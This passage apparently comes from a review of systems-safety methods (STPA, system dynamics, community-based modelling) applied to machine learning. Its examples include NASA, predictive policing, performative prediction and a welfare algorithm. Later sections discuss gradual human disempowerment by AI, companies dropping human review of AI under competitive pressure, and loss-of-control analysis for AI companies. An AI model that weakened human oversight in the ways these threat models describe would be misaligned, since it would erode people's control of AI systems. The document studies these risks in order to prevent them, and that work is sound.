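Leveson's group had begun to build such simulations after the *Columbia* accident. *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005) says that a STAMP analysis needs a system dynamics model as well as the control structure, to show how pressures could weaken that structure over time.

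The first model by Dulac and colleagues had only a few feedback loops. Successful launches raised expectations, which increased the pressure to launch more often. This pressure and budget cuts reduced safety work, while fixing problems made people complacent. In the simulation, risk repeatedly built up unnoticed and then fell. They concluded that a programme should examine its safety most carefully when it seems most successful.

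In a larger model, giving contractors more of NASA's work made little difference to risk at first. Beyond a certain point, NASA could no longer oversee and integrate what they did, and risk rose sharply. A manager who relied on past experience would have seen little harm in each increase until that point.

NASA then asked the group to help assess its new Independent Technical Authority, which was meant to take safety decisions away from managers with schedules to meet. The researchers mapped the control structure and looked for four types of failure: the authority approves something unsafe, blocks something safe, decides too slowly, or makes a good decision that has no effect. They found 250 risks, too many for NASA to assess in detail.

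The researchers narrowed the list using a simulation that joined nine smaller models of things such as staffing, launch rates and the ageing of the shuttles. They tested each model separately before connecting them. For example, the model of safety funding had to produce constant funding when there was no pressure on the budget. They then ran the whole simulation 200 times, varying the settings for the new authority by up to 30% in either direction.

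In more than three-quarters of the runs, the authority kept risk low for a long time, although it slowly weakened through complacency. In the others, it gained credibility at first and then collapsed. Accidents eventually brought in more money for safety, but by then the authority had lost too much influence to use it well. The three-quarters figure depends on the range of settings the researchers chose to try, so it is not NASA's chance of success.

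About 75% of the 250 risks corresponded to variables in the simulation, so the team could rank those risks by how much the variables varied from run to run. STPA does not rank risks by itself. The ranking shows where the outcome is sensitive to the assumptions, but not how likely each risk is.

The simulation also helped to separate early warnings from late ones. A growing number of waivers, which let flights go ahead without meeting a requirement, was a late warning because waivers accumulated only once risk was already rising fast. The number of problems under investigation rose earlier. At first, staff could keep up by investigating faster, which is a balancing response. Once they had too much to do, the loop became reinforcing because they cut corners, their corrections worked less well, and more problems followed.

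Carlucci and colleagues want AI developers to count exceptions to safety rules. These exceptions are much like waivers, so their number might also be a late warning. A company could use a simulation to look for measures that change sooner.

Dulac and colleagues say that more work is needed to check their indicators against NASA itself. Because they built the original model from interviews, accident reports and Leveson's long experience with the agency, its ability to reproduce the decline those sources describe is weak evidence that it can predict a new one. They also say that building such a model takes a lot of effort and expertise.

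Dulac's doctoral thesis at MIT, *A framework for dynamic safety and risk management modeling* (2007), covers the approach. *A Hybrid Approach to the Creation* describes how to base the simulation's structure on the STAMP control structure, so that modellers do not have to start from scratch. *Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis* (Dulac, Owens and colleagues, 2007) applies the approach to Constellation, NASA's programme for a new generation of crewed spacecraft.

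### Where decisions feed back into machine learning

Machine learning researchers have studied similar loops with their own mathematics. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts the loops by the part of the process that a decision changes. It identifies five types, which cover the examples in the 24 papers it reviews.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
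|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses or applies to the system | Speech recognition works badly for non-native speakers, so they stop using it |
| Individual | People's actual characteristics | Recommended news articles shift a reader's opinions |
| Feature | The measurements used for prediction | A borrower repays a loan, and the credit score rises |
| Model | Which cases enter the training data | A lender learns about repayment only from people who received loans |
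| Outcome | The result, before anyone records it | A high interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default |

The hospital has an outcome loop, because an alert leads to treatment that changes whether the patient deteriorates. The hospital's prediction of deterioration makes deterioration less likely, whereas the prediction of default by the lender in the table makes default more likely. An analyst can therefore use the type of loop to decide where to look, but not to determine whether the loop is reinforcing or balancing.

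Pagan and colleagues also warn that a balancing loop is not necessarily stable, as the hospital's cycle shows. Feedback is not always harmful. In one of their simulations, a recommendation system initially underestimated one group's interest in an item, but new clicks corrected the measurements and the bias disappeared. In another simulation, users who did not receive a recommendation left the platform, and new users tended to resemble those who remained. One group shrank from 504 of 1,000 users to 89.

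### Police patrols that create their own evidence

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses the policing loop that Dobbe described. The loop is reinforcing, and it is a model loop because police discover crimes only where they patrol.

The researchers model this as an urn of red and black balls, with one colour for each of two areas. Each day, someone draws a ball at random to decide which area an officer visits, then puts it back. If the officer discovers a crime, the urn gains another ball of the same colour. The share of each colour represents the program's current estimate of that area's share of crime.

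If the two areas have equal crime rates, the share of red balls settles at a random value that depends on the starting numbers, rather than at one half. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the program eventually sends every patrol to the second area, even though every record is accurate.

Reports from residents weaken the loop, because people can report a crime whether or not police are nearby. Ensign and colleagues show that these reports do not remove the error, but their formula implies that the reports can make it small. If reports and discoveries count equally in the example with rates of 10% and 11%, the first area receives about 46% of patrols, close to the correct 48%. This result depends on their assumption that residents report crime at its true rate, though they acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting is uneven between areas.

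Their repair is to discard some of the discoveries. If police visit area A 90% of the time and area B 10% of the time, the program ignores 90% of the crimes discovered in A and 10% of those in B. With crime rates *a* and *b*, the chances that a day adds a record are then:

Area A: 0.9 × *a* × 0.1 = 0.09*a*

Area B: 0.1 × *b* × 0.9 = 0.09*b*

The number of visits no longer matters, so the records reflect the crime rates.

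Ensign and colleagues tested this with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California, and with PredPol, a commercial policing program. Their estimates implied that the busiest area should receive 56.7% of the patrols split between it and the second busiest. In the urn simulation it received all of them, but the repair brought its share close to the correct figure. After the repair, PredPol's predictions also fluctuated around the correct value. The tests covered two areas at a time and assumed that officers discover crime at its true rate. If officers search some people more readily than others, the repair would not correct the records.

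The hospital could not fix its feedback loop this way. It already has an outcome for every patient in the group, and discarding some of those outcomes would not show what would have happened without treatment.

### When retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general theory of predictions that affect what they predict. They ask when repeated retraining will stop changing the model. Let θ stand for the model's settings and D(θ) for the data that result from using it. A model θ* is a stable point if it has the lowest average error, or "loss", on the data that it produces itself:

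θ* = arg min over θ of the average loss of θ on data from D(θ*)

Retraining such a model on its own results returns the same model. The hospital has no stable point because no estimate matches the rate it causes. An estimate of 0.20 or more leads to a recorded rate of 0.10, and an estimate below 0.20 leads to a rate of 0.40. This holds for any threshold above 0.10 and up to 0.40. Perdomo and colleagues give a simpler example, in which the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least ½ and 1 otherwise, so retraining makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 indefinitely.

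They prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if:

ε < γ / β

ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ measures how sharply the loss rises away from its minimum, and β measures how quickly its slope can change. If εβ/γ is 0.5, each retraining at least halves the distance to the stable point, and ten rounds reduce it to less than a thousandth of its original size. For an estimate that minimises squared error, as the hospital's could, γ and β are equal. The condition then holds only if the recorded rate changes by less than the estimate does. A threshold violates it because a tiny change in the estimate can move the recorded rate by 30 percentage points.

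*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves that retraining can converge in more cases if it uses the last two versions of the model instead of only the latest. This would not help the hospital, because there is no stable point to converge to. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, repeats the original conditions for convergence and says that convergence is not guaranteed if any of them fails. Retraining may still converge then, but developers would have to show this another way.

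A stable model can still perform poorly. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable models are close to the best available when the model's effect on the data is weak enough. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that when the effect is stronger, the only stable model can be the one with the highest loss on the data it produces. In some of these cases the convergence condition still holds, so repeated retraining converges to the worst model.

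Even a low loss can be the wrong goal, because it measures errors in prediction and not harm to patients. Suppose the ward responds gradually, treating everyone in the group when the estimate is 0.40, half of them when it is 0.20, and so on in proportion. The recorded rate is then:

0.40 − 0.30 × (*r* / 0.40) = 0.40 − 0.75*r*

The recorded rate now changes by only three-quarters as much as the estimate, so retraining converges. The stable estimate is about 0.23, which matches the recorded rate exactly, but 43% of the group go without early treatment. If the hospital kept the estimate at 0.40, everyone would be treated and only 10% would deteriorate. The model would appear to overstate the risk by 30 percentage points, so a committee that judged it by its accuracy would reject it and choose the 0.23 estimate, even though more patients would deteriorate.

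## Community-based system dynamics: building the model with those affected

The simulation of the hospital alert exposed the harm to patients only because it tracked their outcomes as well as the model's predictions. In community-based system dynamics (CBSD), people who live with a problem help decide what the system dynamics model should track and which causal links it should include.

### From managers to communities

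*Urban Dynamics* was Forrester's first attempt to model a social system. According to Martin and colleagues in *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary*, critics objected that it reflected the assumptions of Forrester and his collaborators and neglected the views of people who lived with urban problems or held different politics. Modellers responded by developing group model building, in which people with a stake in a problem help to build the model.

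A team at the University at Albany spent about 25 years developing techniques for building models with groups of managers. Martinez-Moyano, Pardo and colleagues describe how the facilitators take different roles and follow "scripts", planned exercises for drawing out what participants know. Hovmand, the founding director of the Social System Design Lab at Washington University in St. Louis, set out a version for communities in *Community Based System Dynamics* (2014).

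The main difference is that CBSD leaves modelling skills in the community. CHL's *Group Model Building Facilitation Guide* (2025), from a children's health programme in the Pacific, explains that CBSD builds these skills over several projects. A community with its own modellers can revise a model after the outside experts have left.

### How a session runs

Suppose the hospital invites nurses, patients from the high-risk group, patients' relatives and the data team. The facilitators first ask everyone to sketch a graph of how the problem has changed over time, with one line for the future they hope for and another for the one they fear. Modellers call the agreed graph the reference mode. It determines what the system dynamics model has to explain, so Martin and colleagues warn against choosing it just because the data exist. The data team might draw the AI model's accuracy, while a patient's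 daughter might draw the share of seriously ill patients who received treatment in time.

Participants then list the variables that affect the line on the graph. They write them around a circle, draw arrows from causes to effects, and look for feedback loops in the resulting connection circle.

A nurse might say that staff check vital signs less often in patients without an alert. The software then works from older readings, misses early signs of decline and sends fewer alerts. The hospital's analysts missed this reinforcing loop because they considered how alerts affect treatment but not measurement.

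Between sessions, the modeller tidies the diagram and may turn it into a simulation. Participants then check the result against their experience. *Example GMB Sessions* includes one exercise for community feedback and another for updating the model live. Finally, the group looks for places to intervene. It might propose a minimum number of readings a day for every patient, with or without an alert.

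The modeller leaves with the graphs, a causal diagram, rough estimates of effects and delays, and proposals for action. The arrows in the diagram are still hypotheses, and none of this material is evidence that they are right. The hospital could test the nurse's loop by comparing how often staff take readings from similar patients with and without alerts.

Connolly (2024) tried group model building in two workshops on water management in New Zealand. In a survey and interviews, participants reported a better shared understanding of the issue, but some thought the diagrams needed quantitative analysis as well. Shared understanding helps a group act together, but it can still be wrong.

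### Spending as a stand-in for medical need

*Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) argues that bias can enter during problem formulation, when a team decides what its model should predict. Teams tend to work from a snapshot of data that leaves out feedback and delays, and their members often lack the lived experience of the people their product will affect.

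Their example is an algorithm widely used in the United States to identify patients with complex health needs for extra help. Its designers had it predict health-care spending, assuming that people with greater needs would have spent more. A 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that the algorithm was biased against Black patients. Black Americans have had poorer access to care, so they spend less when equally ill, and the algorithm tended to underestimate their needs.

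Suppose each unit of need costs $1,000 to treat, and the program accepts patients with predicted spending of at least $8,000. Someone who gets care for every need qualifies with 8 units. Someone who gets care for only 60% of his or her needs spends $600 per unit, and qualifies with:

8,000 / 600 ≈ 13.3 units

Even a model that predicted spending perfectly would treat these two patients this way, so testing its accuracy would not expose the problem. In Jackson's terms, the designers relied on the false domain assumption that need leads to spending in the same way for everyone.

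Martin and colleagues think the designers would probably have avoided this mistake if Black patients had helped to formulate the problem. *Using societal context knowledge to foster the responsible application of AI* (Martin, 2023) lists causes the designers overlooked: poor access to care, distrust of the health system, and illnesses left undiagnosed because of clinicians' bias.

The argument is plausible, but nobody has tested it on this case. Experts on health inequality also knew about poor access, and researchers found the bias by studying the algorithm. Patients' knowledge matters most when a cause appears in neither the data nor the research. Prabhakaran and Martin (2020) also give participants the role of negotiating what fairness should mean for the product, which experts cannot decide for them.

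### Collaborative causal theory formation

In *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary*, Martin and colleagues use "causal theory" to mean a person's beliefs about what causes a problem. The theories of managers and designers influence which variables they consider, who they think the product is for, and whether they use machine learning at all. These theories often remain unstated, so nobody can check them.

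"Collaborative causal theory formation" means making causal theories explicit, comparing them with those of other people the product will affect, and combining them into a more complete account, which can then go into the product's requirements. Martin and colleagues propose community-based system dynamics (CBSD) as a way to do this. Its diagrams can contain loops, unlike the causal diagrams common in fairness research. Participants can also include a variable that has no data, because leaving it out would amount to assuming that it has no effect.

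To show what simulation can add, Martin and colleagues model a lender that wants to increase both its profits and borrowers' access to credit. It can lower the minimum credit score or give borrowers with low scores longer to repay. Both policies start in year 10 of a 20-year simulation and increase profits by almost the same amount.

The researchers then compare two groups of borrowers, whose chances of repaying are 80% and 60%. Longer loans raise the average credit score of both groups, especially the second. Lowering the minimum score widens the gap between the groups.

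Martin and colleagues blame the lower minimum for this, but they also report that the scores follow almost the same path with no change of policy. Their results therefore support only the weaker conclusion that lowering the minimum does not narrow the gap. The researchers also built this model without involving borrowers. It is relevant to CBSD because a lender who tracked only profit would have no reason to prefer either policy, while borrowers would have a reason to ask how the policies affected them.

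### A model of trust and AI diagnosis

Participants had more influence on a model described in *Advancing Community Engaged Approaches to Identifying Structural Drivers of Racial Bias* (Kuhlberg, Headen and colleagues, 2020). The model grew out of a workshop for about 70 people at the Data for Black Lives II conference in January 2019. Three organisers later held four monthly video calls on racial bias in medical AI. Eight other people took part, from fields such as public health, education and government. Two to six of them joined each call, and only one attended all four.

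The organisers began with a graph of how accurately an algorithm detects a disease. Participants shifted the focus to the share of people with the disease who receive effective treatment. This brought the rest of the health system into the model, along with people's reasons for avoiding that system.

In the resulting model, people who trust medical care are more likely to attend screening and accept treatment. Successful treatment increases trust, which makes this loop reinforcing. More screening also leads to more missed diagnoses. Some patients with missed diagnoses die, and the memory of their deaths reduces trust and screening, which makes this second loop balancing.

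Participants felt that bad experiences have a more lasting effect than good ones, so the organisers made memories of deaths fade half as fast as memories of successful treatments. They simulated Black and White Americans separately. In the model, Black Americans had less insurance and poorer access to treatment. They also started with less trust and a stronger memory of deaths, reflecting abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated.

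The simulations covered 20 years, with each policy starting in the fifth.

| Policy | Change in the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Encourage screening | The screening rate rises by 15% | The share of Black Americans treated rises by only about 2%, and trust hardly changes |
| Publicise good experiences | People remember successful treatment for eight years instead of five | Treatment rises slightly more than with extra screening, and trust rises much more |
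| Collect more training data | Screening supplies data until the algorithm appears good enough | Treatment rises, but the algorithm still works better for White Americans |

The researchers tried two versions of the third policy. One stopped collecting data when the algorithm's average performance seemed acceptable, and the other made that decision separately for each group. The second version helped less, even though it might seem fairer. Black patients in the model were less likely to return after a missed diagnosis, so fewer of the algorithm's mistakes were discovered.

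Invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose the algorithm detects 80 of 100 cases in one group and 70 of 100 in another. Later visits reveal 80% of the missed cases in the first group, or 16, but only 30% in the second, or 9. The detection rates then appear to be:

First group: 80 / (80 + 16) ≈ 83%

Second group: 70 / (70 + 9) ≈ 89%

The algorithm seems to work better for the group it serves worse, so developers would stop collecting that group's data too soon. A health provider could check for this error by following up a sample of patients with negative results from each group.

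The result for publicity is less informative because it follows closely from an assumption. Trust in the model depends partly on the share of remembered experiences that are good. Suppose there are four successful treatments for every death, and people remember successes for five years and deaths for ten. The share is then:

(4 × 5) / (4 × 5 + 1 × 10) ≈ 67%

If people remember successes for eight years, it rises to:

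(4 × 8) / (4 × 8 + 1 × 10) ≈ 76%

The simulation shows what would follow if publicity made good memories last longer, but not whether a real campaign could do that.

Kuhlberg and colleagues did not compare the model's behaviour with a historical trend, because the model does not represent any particular disease. They used published data for some settings and adjusted others so that the simulation started in balance. They say that the model's behaviour is sensitive to how they modelled trust, and that it may be optimistic to assume developers keep improving an algorithm after release.

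They also argue that validating the model against existing data could be circular, since the data may contain the bias the model is meant to explain. This is a good reason to be careful with records of diagnoses, but it applies less to a well-designed survey of trust, which could show that the model is wrong.

### Mapping a welfare algorithm for an STPA

People outside an organisation can also help draw the control structure for an STPA. Íñigo de Troya, Maurus Enbergs and colleagues tried this in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026). They studied Avola, a program that applies the written rules for welfare benefits in a Dutch city and advises caseworkers on who is eligible. The city describes Avola in a public register of its algorithms.

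Eight people took part in the study, six of them in the mapping workshops. The researchers drew a first map from the register and other documents. In two three-hour workshops, participants corrected and added to it, first alone and then in discussion.

| Participants in the workshops | Examples of what they added |
|---|---|
| Two staff of civil society organisations | Other routes for complaints, such as the courts and the data protection authority; questions about who carried out the risk assessments and whether they were still up to date |
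| Two municipal staff | The politicians who commission and approve the system, and the bodies they report to |
| Two staff of the municipal ombudsman, which mediates between residents and the city | Youth support organisations and counsellors; the possibility that personal data are out of date |

The researchers then combined the six annotated maps and carried out the rest of the STPA themselves. In one loss scenario, Avola uses out-of-date records and wrongly advises against granting a benefit. The caseworker trusts Avola because it seems only to apply the law, and an eligible person is refused the benefit.

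In the next scenario, that person complains, and the city deals with the complaint as a single case. Nobody compares it with others, so the developers never learn that Avola keeps making the same mistake.

The workshops contributed to both scenarios. An ombudsman employee had raised the problem of old data, and civil society staff had asked what happened to complaints and error reports. But an important detail came from the city's assessment of Avola's effects on fundamental rights, which described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. The register mentions this assessment but does not publish it, so the researchers got access through municipal staff.

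De Troya and colleagues report that the participants helped them find hazards they could not have found from the register alone. This does not show how much the workshops added to the unpublished documents, because nobody carried out an STPA using only those documents.

The participants worked on the map but not on the list of losses, which includes "system performance deterioration". A resident might have named unpaid rent or months without an income instead.

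The ombudsman's staff contributed the least. One noted that the meeting between resident and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map, and the other said their work required a completely different way of thinking. They might have contributed more in an interview than they did with a control diagram.

### When people disagree about the cause

Causal theories are easiest to combine when each person knows a different part of the problem, and harder to combine when they contradict one another. In *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness*, Lam (2024) draws separate causal diagrams for rival political views of bias in the United States.

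A bank might lend according to income and credit history. Some people think these records fairly measure whether applicants can repay, so the bank should ignore race. Others think the records reflect past discrimination, so the bank should take race into account to correct for it. Lam associates the first view with the political right and the second with the left. Each side can regard the other's policy as discrimination.

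If *D* is the bank's decision, *A* is the applicant's race and *W* is true creditworthiness, the two standards of fairness are:

Ignoring race: *D* ⊥ *A* | *W*

Correcting for race: *D* ⊥ *A*

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". Under the first standard, equally creditworthy people have the same chance of a loan whatever their race. Under the second, the approval rate is the same for every race.

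If 60% of one group and 40% of another meet the bank's requirements, lending to exactly those people violates the second standard. Whether it meets the first depends on how well income and credit history measure *W* in each group, which the approval rates do not show.

In the health example, researchers could compare spending with other evidence of illness. If there is no such evidence, separate diagrams at least show which arrow people disagree about.

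Lam then combines several ideas in one causal loop diagram. Groups that succeed receive more resources, which helps them succeed again. Limits on their success may eventually let others catch up. A group that benefits from affirmative action may come to depend on it and pay less attention to improving its qualifications. Lam concludes that affirmative action removes disparities in the short term but creates them in the long term, and that ignoring race does the reverse.

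The diagram alone cannot show which of these loops would dominate. Someone with different political views could add a loop in which loans help families build wealth and make their children more creditworthy, and reach the opposite conclusion. The separate diagrams represent both sides of the dispute, but the combined diagram favours one side. If a group is divided this way, the facilitator could keep two models and look for an observation that they predict differently.

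### Who takes part, who builds the model, and what changes

People who attend a modelling session may not be the ones most affected. Kuhlberg and colleagues recruited from people who had already attended a system dynamics workshop at a conference. Neither welfare applicants nor Avola's developers took part in the Dutch study.

De Troya and colleagues chose ombudsman and civil society staff because they understand residents' problems and have the expertise to challenge the city. This choice works well for mapping complaint procedures, but less well for learning why someone gives up before complaining. Martin and colleagues suggest using each session to identify who is missing and inviting them to the next.

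Participants' influence also depends on more than attendance. *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty* (2026) divides participatory modelling into seven components, from setting the scope to evaluating the results, and notes that any one participant is unlikely to be involved in all of them. *How to build a campfire?* (2026) observes that energy modellers have often favoured technical expertise over local knowledge, and that participation can range from consultation to an active role.

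In both projects, the experts kept control of the final model. Kuhlberg's organisers chose the equations and starting values in calls among themselves, and the Dutch researchers drew the first map and merged the others. CBSD addresses this by teaching participants to build models themselves. Martin reports that community groups have learned the basics and begun drawing causal loop diagrams within two hours. Building a simulation takes much more skill, and whoever chooses its numbers can change its conclusions.

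*SYMBIOSIS* (2025) says that specialised notation, complex models and proprietary software exclude many people. It proposes a shared collection of models, with AI tools for understanding and building them. *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty* uses a language model to help define the problem at the outset. This could save time, but it introduces the language model's assumptions at the stage where Martin and colleagues think bias enters. Participants could guard against this by drawing their own graphs before they see the language model's draft.

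A detailed model of a marginalised group's difficulties could also help someone exploit that group. Martin and colleagues recommend treating communities as partners and not just as sources of information. Partnership may give community members a say in what is published, but they cannot control how others use it afterwards.

There is little evidence so far that CBSD has changed a product. Martin writes that Google's Jigsaw unit used his team's "structured societal context knowledge approach" to reduce bias in Perspective API, which rates online comments for toxicity. He does not say whether that work involved CBSD sessions or how much the bias fell. He calls the causal theories from the diagnosis project a "first step".

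The abstract of *Applying Community Based System Dynamics (CBSD) during the Product Development Process*, a conference talk, proposes using the method in product development but gives no results. De Troya and colleagues report no change to Avola or its entry in the register. Martin and colleagues say they have not worked out how a global company could use these methods at scale.

A company could produce better evidence by recording, before and after a session, what it plans to predict. If the designers of the health algorithm had switched from predicting spending to predicting a direct measure of illness, they could have compared the patients each version selected and counted the seriously ill people the first version had missed.

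## Where these methods fall short on social feedback

The hospital's safety committee can reject a retrained model, but there may be nobody with similar power when harm spreads through markets, governments and public opinion.

### Harms without a controller

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control of society without any AI system seizing power. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because economies and governments depend on people's work. Labour has received about 60% of US GDP for over a century. If AI did most of the work, companies would have less reason to serve people with no wages to spend, and governments that taxed AI profits would need their citizens less.

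Companies might make this change under competitive pressure, even if none of them wanted the result. Suppose two companies each decide whether to keep human review of their AI systems. The invented figures show one company's yearly profit:

| | Rival keeps review | Rival drops review |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps review | $10 million | $6 million |
| Company drops review | $12 million | $8 million |

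Each company earns $2 million more by dropping human review, whatever its rival does. Both therefore drop it, and each earns $8 million instead of the $10 million it would earn if both kept it. An STPA of one company could produce the constraint that it must keep human review, but nobody inside that company can remove the $2 million penalty for doing so.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also describes gradual loss of control as a risk with many agents and no single defining event. The lack of such an event is a difficulty for CAST as well, because investigators start from an accident.

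Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts, regulation and protest, but argue that AI would weaken each of them. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that their scenario contains only feedback that reinforces the risk and ignores the conflict and resistance AI would provoke. This is not quite fair, because they do consider resistance. The two sides disagree about how strong it would be, and neither measures it.

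### Regulators and markets as controllers

Leveson's reply, as Dobbe explains her view, is that a control structure can extend beyond the company to governments and regulators. In the example above, analysts could add a regulator that fines companies for dropping human review. The expected fine would have to exceed the $2 million gain:

chance of detection × fine > $2 million

If the regulator detects one violation in four, the fine must be more than $8 million. The diagram now has a controller for the missing constraint, and the analysts can ask what information and powers the controller needs.

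Shipping provides a test of this reply. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, mapped the organisations behind a series of supertanker and ferry accidents. National administrations, insurers and the societies that classify ships all had some influence over safety. But competition in the depressed shipping market of the 1980s neutralised the insurers and national administrations. Shipowners also influenced the classification societies, and neither group kept legislators adequately informed.

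The map partly supports Leveson, because it shows where control failed. But the controllers already existed, and adding them to a diagram would not have made them independent of the shipowners. An insurer that demanded safer ships could presumably lose business to a less strict one.

Dobbe's four conditions for control, described earlier, provide a stricter test. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to think that a government could fail all of them:

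| Condition | How a government could fail it |
|---|---|
| It has the right goal | It depends more on revenue from AI than on its citizens |
| It can affect the process | Restricting AI would weaken it against rival states |
| It can observe the process | GDP grows while people lose influence |
| It understands the process | Officials need AI systems to review the work of other AI systems |

A market is even harder to treat as a controller because it has no goal and no model of the process, although the buyers, insurers and investors in it have both. Analysts can include them in a control structure, but system dynamics is better suited to modeling the combined effect of their decisions.

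Adding a controller can also create a new hazard. If a government shared out the wealth from AI, people would keep an income but come to depend on the government. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue and need their taxpayers less. Leveson's reply therefore works best when a regulator's money, information and political support do not depend on the companies it regulates, and when citizens can still control the regulator.

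### Disagreement about what counts as a loss

The stakeholders in an STPA may disagree about what counts as a loss. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of COMPAS, a risk score used in criminal justice. ProPublica showed that the score's error rates differed between groups. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that it was equally accurate for each group.

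Both can be right. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in one group will reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. The score labels 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second as high-risk, and 80% of the people with that label in each group do reoffend. The shares of non-reoffenders whom the score wrongly labels are then:

First group: 10 / 50 = 20%

Second group: 4 / 80 = 5%

Analysts can respond by listing both unequal accuracy and unequal error rates as losses. But when groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score cannot have both equal accuracy in this sense and equal rates of both kinds of error, and STPA has no rule for choosing between the two constraints. Selbst and colleagues argue that analysts cannot settle the choice with mathematics either, because it depends on which errors matter most in a particular setting.

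Fairness can depend on how someone reaches a decision. Dismissing a worker because of race is illegal, but dismissing the same worker for another reason may be legal, and the worker loses the job either way. This fits poorly with STPA, in which losses are outcomes and analysts are not supposed to name causes in them. Analysts would have to relax that rule to write a loss such as "a worker loses a job because of race".

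The dispute at the hospital is less obvious and concerns the level of risk at which staff should treat patients early. At a risk of 0.20, staff treat five patients early for every one who would otherwise have deteriorated. A patient who fears side effects might want a higher threshold than one who fears that staff will miss an emergency. The hospital's analysis links both missed and unnecessary treatment to the same loss, serious harm, so it does not show how the hospital weighed one against the other.

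STPA at least leaves a record of whose losses the analysts considered. Dobbe warns that safety methods always "impose power relationships" and wants analysts to make these relationships explicit to help the people who need protection.

### What the boundary leaves out

Selbst and colleagues describe a "framing trap", in which developers model too little of the system to tell whether it will meet a social goal such as fairness. For example, some courts use a score to predict whether defendants will return for their hearings, but a judge decides whom to release, so equal recommendations can still lead to unequal treatment. Suppose 30 of 100 defendants in each of two groups are recommended for detention based on their scores. If judges follow the recommendations for the first group but detain another 10 people in the second, the detention rates are 30% and 40%.

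The "ripple effect trap" is the failure to foresee how a new technology will change the people and organisations around it. A judge might defer to a dangerousness score because it looks rigorous, then use such scores differently after seeing hundreds of them. The scores might also lead courts to give less attention to other purposes of sentencing, such as rehabilitation. In one study that Selbst and colleagues cite, two otherwise identical hospitals introduced CT scanners, and radiologists and technicians used them in an existing struggle over who could run the scanners or interpret the results. A control structure drawn before the scanners arrived might have shown the wrong person in charge.

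A boundary can also exclude the people who could be harmed most. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* draws its boundary around an AI company. If someone steals a model, the company loses intellectual property, while society may face the model's uncontrolled spread. Insurance could reduce the company's loss without protecting anyone else.

The researchers reply that combining the two levels would make the analysis too diffuse to produce useful requirements. A separate societal analysis is a reasonable solution, but someone has to do it and get the necessary information from the company.

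Widening the boundary is not enough. Selbst and colleagues accept that a model of everyone and everything connected to a system would lose the benefits of simplifying it. They recommend including at least one technical and one social element, and stating which parts of the system an evaluation covers. De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025), in *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, add that abstraction is also a general principle of sociotechnical systems, so a more social analysis still requires deciding what to leave out.

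### Drift under pressure

A control structure shows an organisation at one point in time, but Rasmussen argues that ordinary work tends to move towards the limit of safety. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for ways to save effort, and both can weaken safety precautions. Safety campaigns counteract these pressures only while they continue.

A simple equation shows the effect. Let *m* be the initial safety margin, *p* the amount that these pressures remove each month, and *c* the amount that a campaign restores:

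margin after *t* months = *m* − (*p* − *c*) × *t*

If *m* is 24 and *p* is 1, then without a campaign the margin disappears after 24 months. A campaign that restores 0.5 a month delays this to month 48. A campaign that restores 1 a month keeps the margin steady, but the decline resumes when the campaign ends.

Few organisations can measure their margin this neatly. Redundant safeguards make it harder, because breaching one usually has no visible effect. In Rasmussen's analysis, decisions by several departments and outside companies contributed to the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge. The ferry had extra equipment, too many passengers and overloaded trucks, and its crew worked under time pressure. The people making these separate decisions were unlikely to see their combined effect.

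Leveson agrees that systems drift, but considers the drift predictable. According to Dobbe, her remedies include leading indicators, audits, accident investigations and reporting systems. These can prompt analysts to update the control structure, although Dobbe notes that people may change their behaviour when they expect an audit.

System dynamics can add the missing time dimension. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* presents a simulation that reproduces the drift in various scenarios, and uses it to look for ways to improve safety. The simulation shows that Rasmussen's mechanism can produce the behaviour he described, but not how quickly a particular organisation is drifting.

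The rules can also become outdated. Rasmussen reports that US regulators typically needed 6 to 10 years to develop detailed safety requirements. US law therefore also gives employers a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. This duty can apply to new technology without a new rule, but only after someone has recognised the hazard.

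An AI company can replace a model much faster than this. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* includes the constraint that safeguards must match a model's capabilities "at all times". To meet this constraint, the company would have to test each new model and adjust the safeguards before staff started using the model. After a replacement, the diagram from the old model's analysis could still be right while the assumptions about what the agent can do are wrong.

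### When people adapt to a safeguard

Rasmussen also found that people often offset a safety improvement by changing their behaviour in ways nobody had predicted. He mentions radar and anti-lock car brakes as examples. If *v* is a car's speed and *a* is how strongly it brakes, its braking distance is:

distance = *v*² / (2*a*)

Suppose new brakes increase the deceleration *a* by 20%. A driver who goes about 10% faster will then need the same distance to stop, since √1.2 ≈ 1.10. The brakes work as designed, but the driver has used the extra safety margin to go faster.

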